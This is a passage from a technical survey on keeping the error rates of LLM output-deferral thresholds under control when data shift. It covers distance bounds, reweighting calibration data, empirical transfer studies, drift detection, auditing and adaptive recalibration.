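expected loss ≤ α + B · [TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)]

With 999 calibration cases, a 5% target and a distance of only 0.001 for each case, this bound is 105%, so it rules out no error rate. Chen and Li's bound for the same shift is 5.1%. The sum grows with n, so labelling more cases weakens the bound, although the extra labels do no harm in practice.

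Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their result as analogous to one for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani. But the prediction-set result uses a weighted average of distances instead of a sum, so it does not get worse as n grows.

Bounds based on distances between the distributions of individual cases also require the cases to be independent. In the previous section's example of 19 tickets from a single customer, every ticket has the same distribution as a new customer's ticket, so all the distances are zero, but the expected error rate is about 9% with a 5% target.

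### Why these bounds need labels from deployment

An operator can't calculate D or the full distance without knowing how often deployment outputs are wrong at each score, and unlabelled data give only the distribution of inputs and scores. The distance between two score distributions is a lower limit on the full distance, so it can show that the bound is weak but not that it is strong. In the previous section's example, the error rate rose to 6.6% when hard inputs became riskier, but the inputs and scores stayed the same, so any distance based on unlabelled data would have been zero.

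An operator who has deployment labels has less need for the bound, because they can measure the error rate at the threshold in use. With 300 randomly sampled deployment cases and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error of that measurement is about 1.3 percentage points.

The operator can use the bound without labels if it knows what share of cases changed. Suppose the operator knows from its records that a new product accounts for 2% of tickets. It must also assume that the other 98% have not changed. The distance is then at most 0.02, so the expected error rate is at most 7% for a 5% target, however badly the model handles the new product.

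### Changing only precision and temperature

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the effect of changing the scoring process while keeping the questions, prompts and trained models the same. They used eight small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks on which the model picks from a fixed list of answers. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

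The audit tested prediction sets rather than deferral. Its target coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, was 90%. A set that misses the right answer is not the same as a wrong output accepted without review, so the numbers below are not error rates for a system that defers to reviewers.

In the main test, the deployed models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated them first in that configuration and then in each of the other 11. The table shows averages over the eight models. "Worst" uses each model's most harmful calibration configuration. The average set sizes are calculated from the published results for each model.

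| Benchmark | Answers per set, same configuration | Coverage, same configuration | Coverage, other configurations | Coverage, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7.1 | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (topic labels) | 1.6 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 1.0 | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The lowest coverage for a single model on MMLU-Pro was 44.3%. On MobileActions, mismatched calibration hardly affected coverage. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia, coverage rose from 90.8% with matched calibration to an average of 94.6% with mismatched calibration.

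Temperature can cause such losses because it changes what a given probability means. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a raw score 2 lower than the wrong one. The model gives the right answer a probability of 27% at a temperature of 2 and 1.8% at 0.5. A rule calibrated at the higher temperature that keeps every answer above 20% would include the right answer at that temperature but drop it at 0.5. In a deferral system, as the previous section showed, the same change can push an output above λ without making it more likely to be right.

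The table also suggests why the loss was larger on some benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, model uncertainty was so high that sets needed about seven answers to reach 90%. Mismatched calibration cut this to about four, and many of the discarded answers were right. On MobileActions, a single answer was usually enough, so a moderate change in the threshold made little difference. The loss was larger wherever the matched sets were larger, though four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

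Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicted how much coverage would fall when the configuration changed. When they varied the deployment temperature at 4-bit precision, worst-case coverage on DBpedia ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. They conclude that precision and temperature can each cause failures alone, but their averages do not show this, because the calibration configurations varied in both settings even when one was held fixed in deployment.

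Calibrating on a mixture of all 12 configurations still gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating separately for each configuration and using the most cautious of the 12 thresholds raised average coverage to about 92%, with 7.5 answers per set. The equivalent for deferral would be to use the highest λ. This keeps the expected overall error rate within the target in any of the listed configurations, but an operator who knows which configuration will run can avoid the extra review by calibrating on that one.

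### Moving a threshold from one mathematics set to another

Chen and Li measured the overall error rate directly in their Tail-CRC experiments. With a target of 6.5%, they set thresholds on DAPO, whose answers are mostly whole numbers, and applied them unchanged to the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH.

| 4B model | Wrong answers released on DAPO | On Omni-MATH, DAPO threshold | On Omni-MATH, recalibrated |
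|---|---|---|---|
| Lower token limit | 5.0% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| Higher token limit | 6.3% | 12.8% | 5.8% |

The thresholds transferred from DAPO to Omni-MATH gave no protection. They had accepted every valid answer on DAPO, where the model made few errors, and they did the same on Omni-MATH, so the error rate rose to the model's base error rate. An operator could easily mistake such a threshold for a safe one because it meets its target during calibration and sends nothing to reviewers, but it gives no basis for choosing which answers to defer if the model starts making more mistakes.

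The 8B model made more errors on DAPO, so its thresholds did reject some answers there. How well the thresholds transferred depended on whether the score used only the final answer or the whole passage after the model's reasoning. The final-answer score favours short whole numbers, but 263 of the 300 Omni-MATH test problems had reference answers that were not single whole numbers. Over two training runs, the final-answer score accepted 42 right answers to these problems at the lower token limit and 44 at the higher limit, while the passage score accepted 90 and 94.

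In one case, the final-answer score rejected the correct answer −2 − √3 on Omni-MATH but accepted a wrong whole number on DAPO. The passage score got both decisions right. When the form of the answer changes, a score that depends on it can release confident mistakes and send correct answers to reviewers.

### Email filters and factual claims

*ConformalGuard* tested a similar transfer for models that flag suspicious email. An error was a false alarm, meaning a legitimate email that scored above the threshold, and the target was 1% of legitimate emails. The legitimate emails came from the public Enron and SpamAssassin collections. The models were BERT, an older language model trained for this task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received only a prompt.

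| Scorer | Tested on | False alarms, calibrated on the same source | False alarms, calibrated on the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SpamAssassin | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |

BERT's false-alarm rate was double its target when it was calibrated on Enron, while GPT-4o failed on the reverse transfer, to Enron. The pair of sources alone therefore did not determine which transfer would fail. The evidence for GPT-4o is stronger, since its false alarms rose from about 3 to about 53 in 3,110 emails, while BERT's rose from about 9 to 17 in 801.

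Coarse scores probably explain part of the pattern. GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores in the whole experiment and Claude only 11, so their thresholds could move only in steps. A small difference between calibration sets can therefore have either no effect or a large one. Claude's false-alarm rates were the same with either calibration source, which suggests that both sources led to the same threshold. For GPT-4o, calibrating on SpamAssassin seems to have allowed a looser threshold that met the target on SpamAssassin but not on Enron.

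The false-alarm rates rose by at most 1.6 points, even though a simple classifier could identify which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. With accuracy that high, the distance between the texts is probably close to 1, so a bound based on that distance would be useless. The rates rose so little because most of what distinguishes the two collections has little effect on whether a legitimate email looks suspicious.

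*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* studied systems that split an LLM's answer into claims and remove those with low scores. Calibration sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. In tests on biographies, mathematics and search questions, this guarantee failed under distribution shift and when misleading additions (distractors) were present. It held only when the calibration data closely matched the data in deployment.

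The study counts an empty answer as factual because it contains no false claims. A filter could therefore appear to withstand a shift by deleting every claim, so the study also reports how often an answer keeps at least one. The acceptance rate serves the same purpose for a deferral system.

### Ten kinds of shifted data

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, compared several deferral rules on the same shifts. Their models choose from a list of options and give each a probability, as a system that routes customer messages might. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four ordinary tasks, including news topics and film reviews, and then tested them in ten changed environments:

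- Three had new subject matter: banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 topics, and exam questions from MMLU.
- Two had news stories with very unequal numbers per topic.
- One had customer requests of which half fitted none of the listed intents, with "none of the above" as an option.
- Four changed the list of options by reordering it, rewording it, adding a near-duplicate or removing the right answer.

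The target was an accepted error rate of 10%. Most rules used Learn then Test with a failure probability of 10% and were calibrated on the ordinary tasks and two other datasets that stood in for future shifts. The table leaves out the environment with no right answer, where every accepted output is wrong. Three training runs on the other nine environments give 27 tests for each model. The acceptance and error rates are averages over these nine environments.

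| Rule | 0.6B: tests above 10% | 0.6B: accepted / wrong | 4B: tests above 10% | 4B: accepted / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the conformal set has one option | 14 | 54% / 24.5% | 9 | 74% / 12.1% |
| Highest option probability, certified | 15 | 43% / 16.0% | 5 | 56% / 7.7% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 5 | 38% / 6.4% | 3 | 56% / 4.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 | 33% / 5.2% | 6 | 60% / 6.2% |
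| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 33% / 5.8% | 2 | 53% / 3.8% |

The first rule was not designed to limit the accepted error rate. The next two used the same certification procedure and calibration data, so the difference between them comes from the score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the highest probability does not transfer between tasks with different numbers of options. The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap in probability between the two most likely ones.

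The last rule certifies one threshold on the ordinary tasks and another on the stand-in shifts, then applies the stricter one to every input. It exceeded the target least often, but Saeed and colleagues identified it only after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test. All the counts are rough because the three training runs share test questions.

At a 5% target, the full method never exceeded the limit, but only because it accepted 0% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. When the right answer was missing from the list, it still accepted about 60% of outputs, all of them wrong. With the larger model, it deferred 72% of outputs in one training run and 14% in another. A confidence threshold cannot reliably catch a missing answer if the model is confident in the next-best option.

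### Which drift tests worked

Saeed and colleagues also tested two ways to detect a shift without labels. Each simulated stream had 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 in which some or all came from a changed environment. One test measured how far each input's internal representation was from those of ordinary inputs and kept a running total of unusual distances. The other counted the model's predicted labels in a window of 50 inputs and compared them with the usual frequencies. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm for the 0.6B and 4B models when all the later inputs had changed.

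| Change | Distance test | Predicted-label test |
|---|---|---|
| New subject matter | 97% / 98% | 97% / 94% |
| Requests outside the listed intents | 98% / 98% | 94% / 98% |
| Unequal topic frequencies | 0% / 0% | 95% / 99% |
| Altered option lists | 1% / 0% | 70% / 64% |
| No change (false alarms) | 6% / 5% | 6% / 10% |

The distance test usually detected new subject matter within about 12 inputs. It could not detect altered option lists because it used only the input text. Tests based on confidence missed the change in topic frequencies because each story still looked ordinary on its own. The predicted-label test detected that change after about 36 inputs, but on the larger model its false alarm rate was twice the intended 5%.

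After an alarm, the system switched to its stricter threshold, but this did not always make its decisions safer. On the MMLU questions, the switch cut the share of streams above the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests outside the listed intents, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model. The stricter threshold cut acceptance from 14% to 5% there, but the answers it still accepted were slightly less accurate.

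### What predicts a large rise

The overall error rate in deployment is the product of two numbers:

E_Q(λ) = base error rate × share of wrong outputs that score above λ

In the worked example, these are 25% and 49/250, and their product is 4.9%. A shift can multiply the base error rate without raising E_Q if the new mistakes have low scores. Saeed and colleagues' streams include clear examples. The table shows the fine-tuned models' accuracy in three environments and the results there under the certified uncertainty score. The accuracy figures are averages over three training runs, and the other figures come from one run.

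| Environment | Accuracy, 0.6B / 4B | Accepted, 0.6B / 4B | Wrong among accepted, 0.6B / 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests | 19% / 56% | 0% / 0% | none accepted |
| Financial tweets | 38% / 60% | 0% / 0% | none accepted |
| MMLU exam questions | 47% / 71% | 18% / 67% | 27% / 16% |

The models were least accurate on banking requests, but their confidence fell too, so the system deferred all of them. The exam questions did more harm because they resembled the ordinary tasks and the models stayed confident when they were wrong. A large drop in accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of a failed threshold, though it means more work for reviewers.

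Distance from the calibration data was no better. When Saeed and colleagues used distance alone to rank outputs by their risk of error, the AUROC was 54% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger one, where 50% is random guessing. Adding it to the other signals made the system exceed its targets more often. Across the three targets tested, failed tests rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. A drift alarm can show an operator that the calibration data are out of date, but it doesn't measure how many errors the system is releasing.

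Some warning signs are visible before deployment. A threshold that accepts everything offers no protection if the base error rate rises, as with Tail-CRC's smaller model. Scores that depend on temperature, the number of options or the form of the answer are risky if any of these might change. Error rates can rise further on hard tasks, because there are more wrong outputs that a change in scoring could push above λ. None of these signs shows how large the rise will be. A threshold that works on the original data can still fail on new data, and most of the thresholds in Kotte's 16 transfers between datasets missed their target. The operator can measure the share of wrong outputs above λ only by labelling cases from the new source, including some that the system would accept.

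## Reweighting the calibration data

An operator with old labels but no new ones can try to reweight the calibration set to resemble deployment. If hard inputs are becoming more common, the operator can give each hard calibration case more weight when setting the threshold. This works under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of an error on any given input does not. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants an LLM to summarise clinical notes. It has notes with reference summaries from another hospital, but its own notes are unlabelled and have a different seasonal mix of diagnoses.

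### The weighted threshold rule

Angelopoulos and colleagues give each calibration case the weight

w(x) = density of x in deployment / density of x at calibration

When inputs fall into a few types, these densities are just the shares of each type. In the earlier example, hard inputs rise from 20% to 50% of the total. A routine case then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a hard case has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. At the old threshold, accepted errors are 2% of routine inputs and 10% of hard ones, so the weighted error rate is

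0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 6%

This is the true error rate in deployment, calculated without new labels. Multiplying by the ratio replaces each type's old share with its new one.

For a new input x, the rule picks the smallest λ that satisfies

[w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B] / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)] ≤ α

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. Suppose the calibration set has 800 routine cases and 200 hard ones, and the old threshold accepts 16 routine errors and 20 hard ones. Unweighted, that is 36 errors in 1,000 cases, well within a 5% target. With weights of 0.625 for routine cases and 2.5 for hard ones, the total becomes 16 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 60, so λ has to rise. The weighted total must fall to about 49 if the new input is routine and about 48 if it is hard, because the margin for the new case grows with its weight.

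The proof follows the earlier one, except that the cases in the pool are no longer equally likely to be the deployment case. If the cases are independent, each case's probability is proportional to its weight, so a hard case in this example is four times as likely as a routine one. The expected loss is then the weighted average of the losses over the pool, which the rule keeps at or below α.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/1,562.5, so the 1,000 calibration cases give about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. The estimated error rate at the old threshold is less precise than this suggests, about as precise as an estimate from 470 labelled deployment cases, because most of the weighted errors come from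 the 200 hard cases.

### Changes that the weights miss

In the other variant of the example, hard inputs become riskier but no more common, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. The overall error rate is 6.6%, but the weighted estimate is still 3.6%. Weights that also depended on whether the output was wrong could correct this, but the operator would need deployment labels to calculate them. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise concludes that a labelled audit is needed to find whatever unlabelled checks cannot detect.

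Label shift needs weights of a different kind. If right and wrong outputs each keep their distribution of scores, the operator can estimate the new base error rate from the acceptance rate. In the worked example with 999 cases, the system accepts 19.6% of wrong outputs and 46.9% of right ones, or 40% overall. If acceptance falls to 36% in deployment, the new base error rate μ satisfies

0.196μ + 0.469(1 − μ) = 0.36

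which gives μ = 40%, up from 25%. Each wrong calibration output then gets a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and each right one gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, which brings the weighted overall error rate to the 7.8% calculated earlier for this shift. The estimate is sensitive, since an error of 1 percentage point in the acceptance rate moves μ by almost 4 points. If the score did not separate right from wrong outputs at all, the acceptance rate would reveal nothing about μ.

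The operator also has to know which kind of shift occurred. In the earlier example, where the data were consistent with both kinds of shift, covariate-shift weights would give an estimated error rate of 4% even if the true rate were 17%.

### Estimating the weights for text

Real prompts do not come in two labelled types, and almost no long prompt appears twice, so nobody can count how often each one occurs. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. It works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If the classifier gives a prompt x a probability p(x) of being new, then

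w(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new prompts in the two-type example, 500 of the 700 hard prompts are new. The classifier should therefore give a hard prompt a 71% probability of being new, which converts to a weight of 2.5. Training the classifier doesn't require correctness labels. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the weights only have to be right up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels in the threshold rule.

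Zollo and colleagues used such a classifier to bound a chatbot's median toxicity, as scored by another model. They had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary queries and 38,961 unscored queries from people trying to provoke harmful answers. They trained the classifier on a fifth of each set, then kept each remaining ordinary case with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the kept cases resembled the unscored queries. In the two-type example, this would keep all 200 hard cases and about a quarter of the 800 routine ones, leaving 400 cases in the deployment mix. If the weights were right, an operator could run Learn then Test on the kept cases as usual.

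The unweighted bound failed because it was 0.00078, just below the actual median toxicity of 0.00083. The weighted bound, which included a correction for errors in the weights, held at 0.01541, but this was about 19 times the actual value. An operator with a similarly loose bound on an error rate would have to defer far more outputs than necessary.

### Poor overlap and extreme weights

Reweighting can't make up for kinds of input that are missing from the calibration set. If a company launches a product after calibration, reweighting the old tickets can't be used to estimate how often the model is wrong about that product. If the weights are correct, the rule safely defers these inputs, because an input that is much more common in deployment than in calibration has a very large weight. With a 5% target, the system defers any input whose weight is more than a nineteenth of the total calibration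 weight.

Reweighting can also greatly reduce the effective sample size under less extreme shifts. Suppose hard inputs are 2% of calibration cases and 50% of deployment cases. Each hard case then has a weight of 25, and 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 78. Aldirawi and colleagues note that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping them reduces variability but generally introduces bias. If the operator capped the weights at 10 in this example, the estimated error rate at the old threshold would fall from 6% to 4.3%, so the threshold would appear to meet a 5% target when it doesn't.

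Errors in the classifier have the same effect. If its estimate of the share of hard inputs in deployment were 37.5% when the true share was 50%, the weighted error rate would be 5% instead of 6%.

If a classifier tells calibration prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly, as with the two email collections in the *ConformalGuard* experiment, the weights are extreme even if the shift does little harm. An operator can get milder weights by using a coarser embedding, but the coarser embedding may leave out whatever causes the errors. For example, if deployment prompts get longer and the model makes more mistakes on long prompts, an embedding that captures only the topic gives weights close to 1.

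### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, applied this kind of weighting to LLMs. They argue that a large shift can give the new input so much weight that the prediction set must include every possible answer. To avoid this, they replace the new input's weight with a fixed value. The 2025 version used 1 by default, but their theorem requires a value at least as large as every calibration weight, and some weights can exceed 1. Their 2026 revision uses the largest calibration weight.

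With this choice, the new case receives at least 1/(effective sample size + 1) of the total weight. A deferral system that made the same choice with a 5% target would therefore defer everything if its effective sample size were below 19, which is also the minimum sample size for ordinary calibration.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 six-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open models such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. They targeted 90% coverage by the prediction sets, not an error rate among accepted outputs.

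Without weights, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs fell below 90%. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and reduced the number of bad failures, but it made the sets modestly larger. Coverage usually improved most where unweighted calibration had performed worst. Results were similar across three embedding models and three types of classifier.

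It is less clear that the weights favoured the most relevant calibration questions. Questions from two subjects may barely overlap, and a larger shift also increases the margin for the new case, which enlarges the sets regardless of which questions the weights favour. When Lin and colleagues reduced that margin, coverage could again fall short on pairs with a large shift. Under the theorem, coverage can also fall below 90% by an amount that depends on the remaining difference between the two subjects' scores, which the operator can't measure without labels.

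### Weights fixed in advance

An operator who keeps labelling new cases can give recent ones more weight. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, allow any weights w₁, …, wₙ between 0 and 1, as long as the operator chooses them without looking at the data. The threshold is the smallest λ that satisfies

[w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B] / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α

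For losses between 0 and B, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + B · [w̃₁ · TV(Z, Z¹) + … + w̃ₙ · TV(Z, Zⁿ)]

Here Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is that sequence with case i and the new case swapped. TV is again total variation distance, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the penalty is zero and any fixed weights are valid.

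The bound holds under any distribution shift, including a change in how often the model is wrong on the same inputs. Its penalty is a weighted average of distances, as in the earlier result for prediction sets. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case.

Suppose the process drifts by a total variation distance of 0.0001 with each case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the penalty could be as high as 10 percentage points. If the most recent case has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, the penalty is at most about 2 points. Farinhas and colleagues show that, if the distance grows steadily with a case's age, weights of this form follow from balancing a smaller penalty against spreading the weight over more cases. The balance is needed because minimising the penalty alone would give every calibration case a weight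 of zero, leaving no data.

Recency weights also raise the margin for the new case. With a decay of 0.99, the weights add up to less than 99 no matter how many cases the operator labels, so the margin always exceeds 1%. This makes a 1% target impossible, and the system defers everything.

These weights can correct for the variant in which hard inputs become riskier. Suppose the last 200 of 1,000 labelled cases came after that change. At the old threshold, the unweighted error rate is 4.2%, below the 5% target. With a decay of 0.99, about 87% of the weight falls on the cases after the change, so the weighted error rate is 6.2% and the threshold has to rise. The correction comes from the 200 new labels, which must include outputs that the system would accept.

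Farinhas and colleagues tested a decay of 0.99 on simulated sequences of 2,000 cases. A model predicted which of ten labels applied to each case, and the loss was the share of true labels it missed. The target loss was 20%. The table shows average losses over ten trials.

| Simulated data | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two sudden changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
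| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

Recency weights met the target on average in all three settings, though they made the method somewhat more conservative when the distribution hadn't changed. After a sudden change, the loss still took time to return to the target. In these settings, the true label also became available after every prediction, which few LLM operators can arrange. The guarantee only bounds the expected loss by α plus the penalty, which an operator usually can't calculate.

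### Certify or Refuse

The methods above do not guarantee that the system will accept any minimum share of inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers two requirements under covariate shift. At most a share α of accepted outputs may be wrong, and the system must accept at least a share β of deployment inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns a threshold that meets both requirements or returns none. Yu and Liu's joint certificate gives the same guarantee without a shift. SCoRE can limit the error rate among accepted outputs under covariate shift but does not guarantee a minimum acceptance rate.

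Unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to check acceptance, while the limit on errors requires labelled calibration cases, which the method reweights. The amount of data depends on the slack s, the gap between β and the highest acceptance rate at which the error target is achievable. Up to constants and logarithms, and for known weights, the operator needs

labelled cases ≈ β/(κs)² and unlabelled inputs ≈ β/s²

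where κ measures how far the chance of error exceeds α on the riskiest inputs accepted at that highest rate. If the achievable rate is 70%, asking for 65% instead of 60% halves the slack and quadruples both requirements. No method can need substantially less when the weights are unknown.

Knowing that the weights stay below some limit is not enough. Suppose the system accepts so many different inputs that none appears twice in the operator's data. It gets half of all inputs wrong, and no visible feature separates the two halves. Deployment might draw only on the inputs the model gets right or only on those it gets wrong, so the error rate could be 0% or 100%. No weight exceeds 2 in either case, and the labelled calibration data and unlabelled deployment inputs look the same in both. A valid method cannot certify the system when the error rate is 100%, so it cannot do so when the error rate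 is 0% either. Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. With α and β both at 50% and a weight limit of 2 or more, there are always achievable targets that a valid method fails to certify at least half the time, however much data it has.

The practical method therefore assumes that the weight is the same for every input within a group, where the operator defines the groups in advance. It estimates each group's weight from the group's shares of the old and new inputs, and makes the error test stricter to allow for mistakes in those estimates. If the mix within a group shifts towards harder inputs, the method can certify an unsafe threshold without warning, as happened in a simulation designed to break it.

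In 1,024 simulated settings that satisfied the assumptions, a version with known weights issued certificates in 583 and the version with estimated weights in only 8. Neither issued an invalid certificate. A simple method that used estimates without safety margins issued certificates in every setting, but its failure rate was significantly too high in 662. In one setting, the version with known weights needed 16,384 cases to certify reliably and the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, though some of this difference came from other features of the two versions. With about a million cases, the method always succeeded with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

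Liu and colleagues then tested the method on real questions, calibrating on SQuAD questions about Wikipedia passages and deploying on NewsQA questions about news articles. The system had to accept at least 60% of questions, with at most 10% of accepted answers wrong. The method refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 each with Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The NewsQA labels, which the method had not used, suggested that the target could not be met. At a 10% error rate among accepted answers, Llama could answer about 5% of questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at 20%, DeepSeek could answer about 53%. The simple method without margins reported success in 99.9% of the Llama runs, but 27.8% of the accepted answers in those runs were wrong.

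Refusing was therefore correct, but the refusals alone are weak evidence that the target was unachievable, because the method also refused in most of the simulated settings where the version with known weights could issue a certificate. An operator who gets a refusal still needs labelled deployment cases to tell whether the target is unachievable or the method needs more data.

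## Monitoring and recalibrating during deployment

Reviewers label only the outputs that the system defers, so errors among accepted outputs can rise without appearing in their records. The operator therefore needs labels for accepted outputs too.

### Auditing accepted outputs

The operator can get these labels by auditing a random sample of accepted outputs. In the earlier example where hard inputs became riskier, the system accepts 7,200 of every 10,000 outputs, and 660 of those are wrong. If each accepted output has a 10% chance of being audited, auditors check about 720 and find about 66 errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 660 errors, or 6.6% of all inputs and 9.2% of accepted outputs. The 6.6% estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points.

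The operator can estimate the number of errors more precisely with the same number of audits by checking doubtful outputs more often. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 outputs in a day, of which 200 score just above λ and contain 24 errors, while the other 800 contain 6. Auditing all of them at a rate of 10% takes about 100 audits and estimates the total of 30 errors with a standard deviation of 16. Auditing 25% of the doubtful group and 6.25% of the rest also takes about 100 audits. Each error found is weighted by 1/π, where π is its probability of being audited, so it counts as 4 errors in the doubtful group and 16 in the other. The standard deviation falls to 13. Auditing all outputs at the same rate would take about 156 audits to match that. Every accepted output still needs some chance of an audit, or a new kind of error in high-scoring outputs could go unnoticed.

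Ziyu Xu, Nikos Karampatziakis and Paul Mineiro use this kind of selective labelling in *Active, Anytime-Valid Risk Controlling Prediction Sets* (2024). "Active" means the operator chooses how likely each case is to be labelled. "Anytime-valid" means the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the results as often as they like.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A different approach adjusts the threshold after every output. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. For a deferral system, the rule is

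λ(t+1) = λ(t) + γ · (loss(t) − α)

where loss(t) is 1 if the system accepted output t and it was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the threshold moves. With γ at 0.01 and a 5% target, an accepted error raises λ by 0.0095 and any other result lowers it by 0.0005. Nineteen outputs without an accepted error therefore cancel out one error.

Adding up the changes over T outputs gives

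average loss = α + (λ(T+1) − λ(1)) / (γT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the system defers everything once λ reaches 1. The loss is then 0 and λ falls, so λ can never exceed 1 + γ. The average loss is therefore at most α + (1 + γ − λ(1))/(γT). Starting from λ = 0.8, the average loss exceeds α by at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 outputs and 0.2 points after 10,000. The bound follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary.

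However, the long-run average can meet the target even when errors come in bursts. If λ has drifted down to 0 during a quiet period and the model then becomes confidently wrong, the system releases more than 100 errors before λ reaches 1. On a day with 200 inputs, it could release as many as 111 errors against a target of 10. Raising γ to 0.1 cuts the possible excess from about 101 errors to about 11, but each error then raises λ by almost 0.1, so the reviewers' workload fluctuates more.

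The rule also controls the overall error rate, not the accepted error rate. If the model is always wrong, the system ends up accepting one output in twenty, which meets a 5% overall target although every accepted output is wrong. Kotte notes that the accepted error rate settles near α divided by the acceptance rate. That is 20% for a system with a 5% target that accepts a quarter of its outputs. An operator could instead update λ only after accepted outputs, but the threshold might then rise above every score and stay there, because deferred outputs would no longer lower it.

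Adaptive conformal inference also needs a label for every accepted output. If the operator audits accepted outputs at random instead, the update can use the loss divided by the audit probability for audited outputs and 0 for the rest. At a 10% audit rate and γ = 0.01, each error found raises λ by about 0.1. The update then controls the average of these estimated losses, which differs from the true average because of random sampling.

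### Tests that allow repeated checks

An ordinary test at δ = 10% is valid if the operator runs it once. If they rerun it every day and stop at the first pass, an unsafe threshold gets many chances to pass by luck. Betting tests, which Kotte used to certify thresholds, avoid this problem.

For a fixed threshold, the stake, or wealth, starts at 1. After each audited accepted output, the operator multiplies it by

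1 + κ(α − loss)

where κ is the size of the bet, set before the audit. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected multiplier is at most 1, which keeps the chance of ever reaching 1/δ at or below δ. The operator can therefore certify the threshold as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, however many times they have looked.

The largest safe bet is κ = 1/(1 − α), since anything larger could make the wealth negative. With a 5% target, each correct output then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and an error reduces it to zero. After 45 audits without an error, the wealth is 10.06, enough to certify the threshold at δ = 10%. The exact binomial test also requires 45 audits. At a 10% audit rate, the system releases about 450 outputs during that time.

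With smaller bets, the wealth can recover after an error. When κ is 0.5, a correct output multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and an error multiplies it by 0.525, so each error cancels the gain from about 26 correct outputs. The operator needs 94 audits if none finds an error, or 148 if two do.

The same idea works in reverse as an alarm. Kotte describes a version for accepted outputs that bets on errors, multiplying the wealth by 1 + κ(loss − α). If the error rate stays within the target, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. The table shows roughly how long each test takes with a 5% target, δ at 10%, a 10% audit rate and the best bet for the true error rate. In practice, the operator doesn't know that rate, so each test needs somewhat more audits.

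| True accepted error rate | Result | Audits | Outputs released meanwhile | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Certified | 45 | 450 | 0 |
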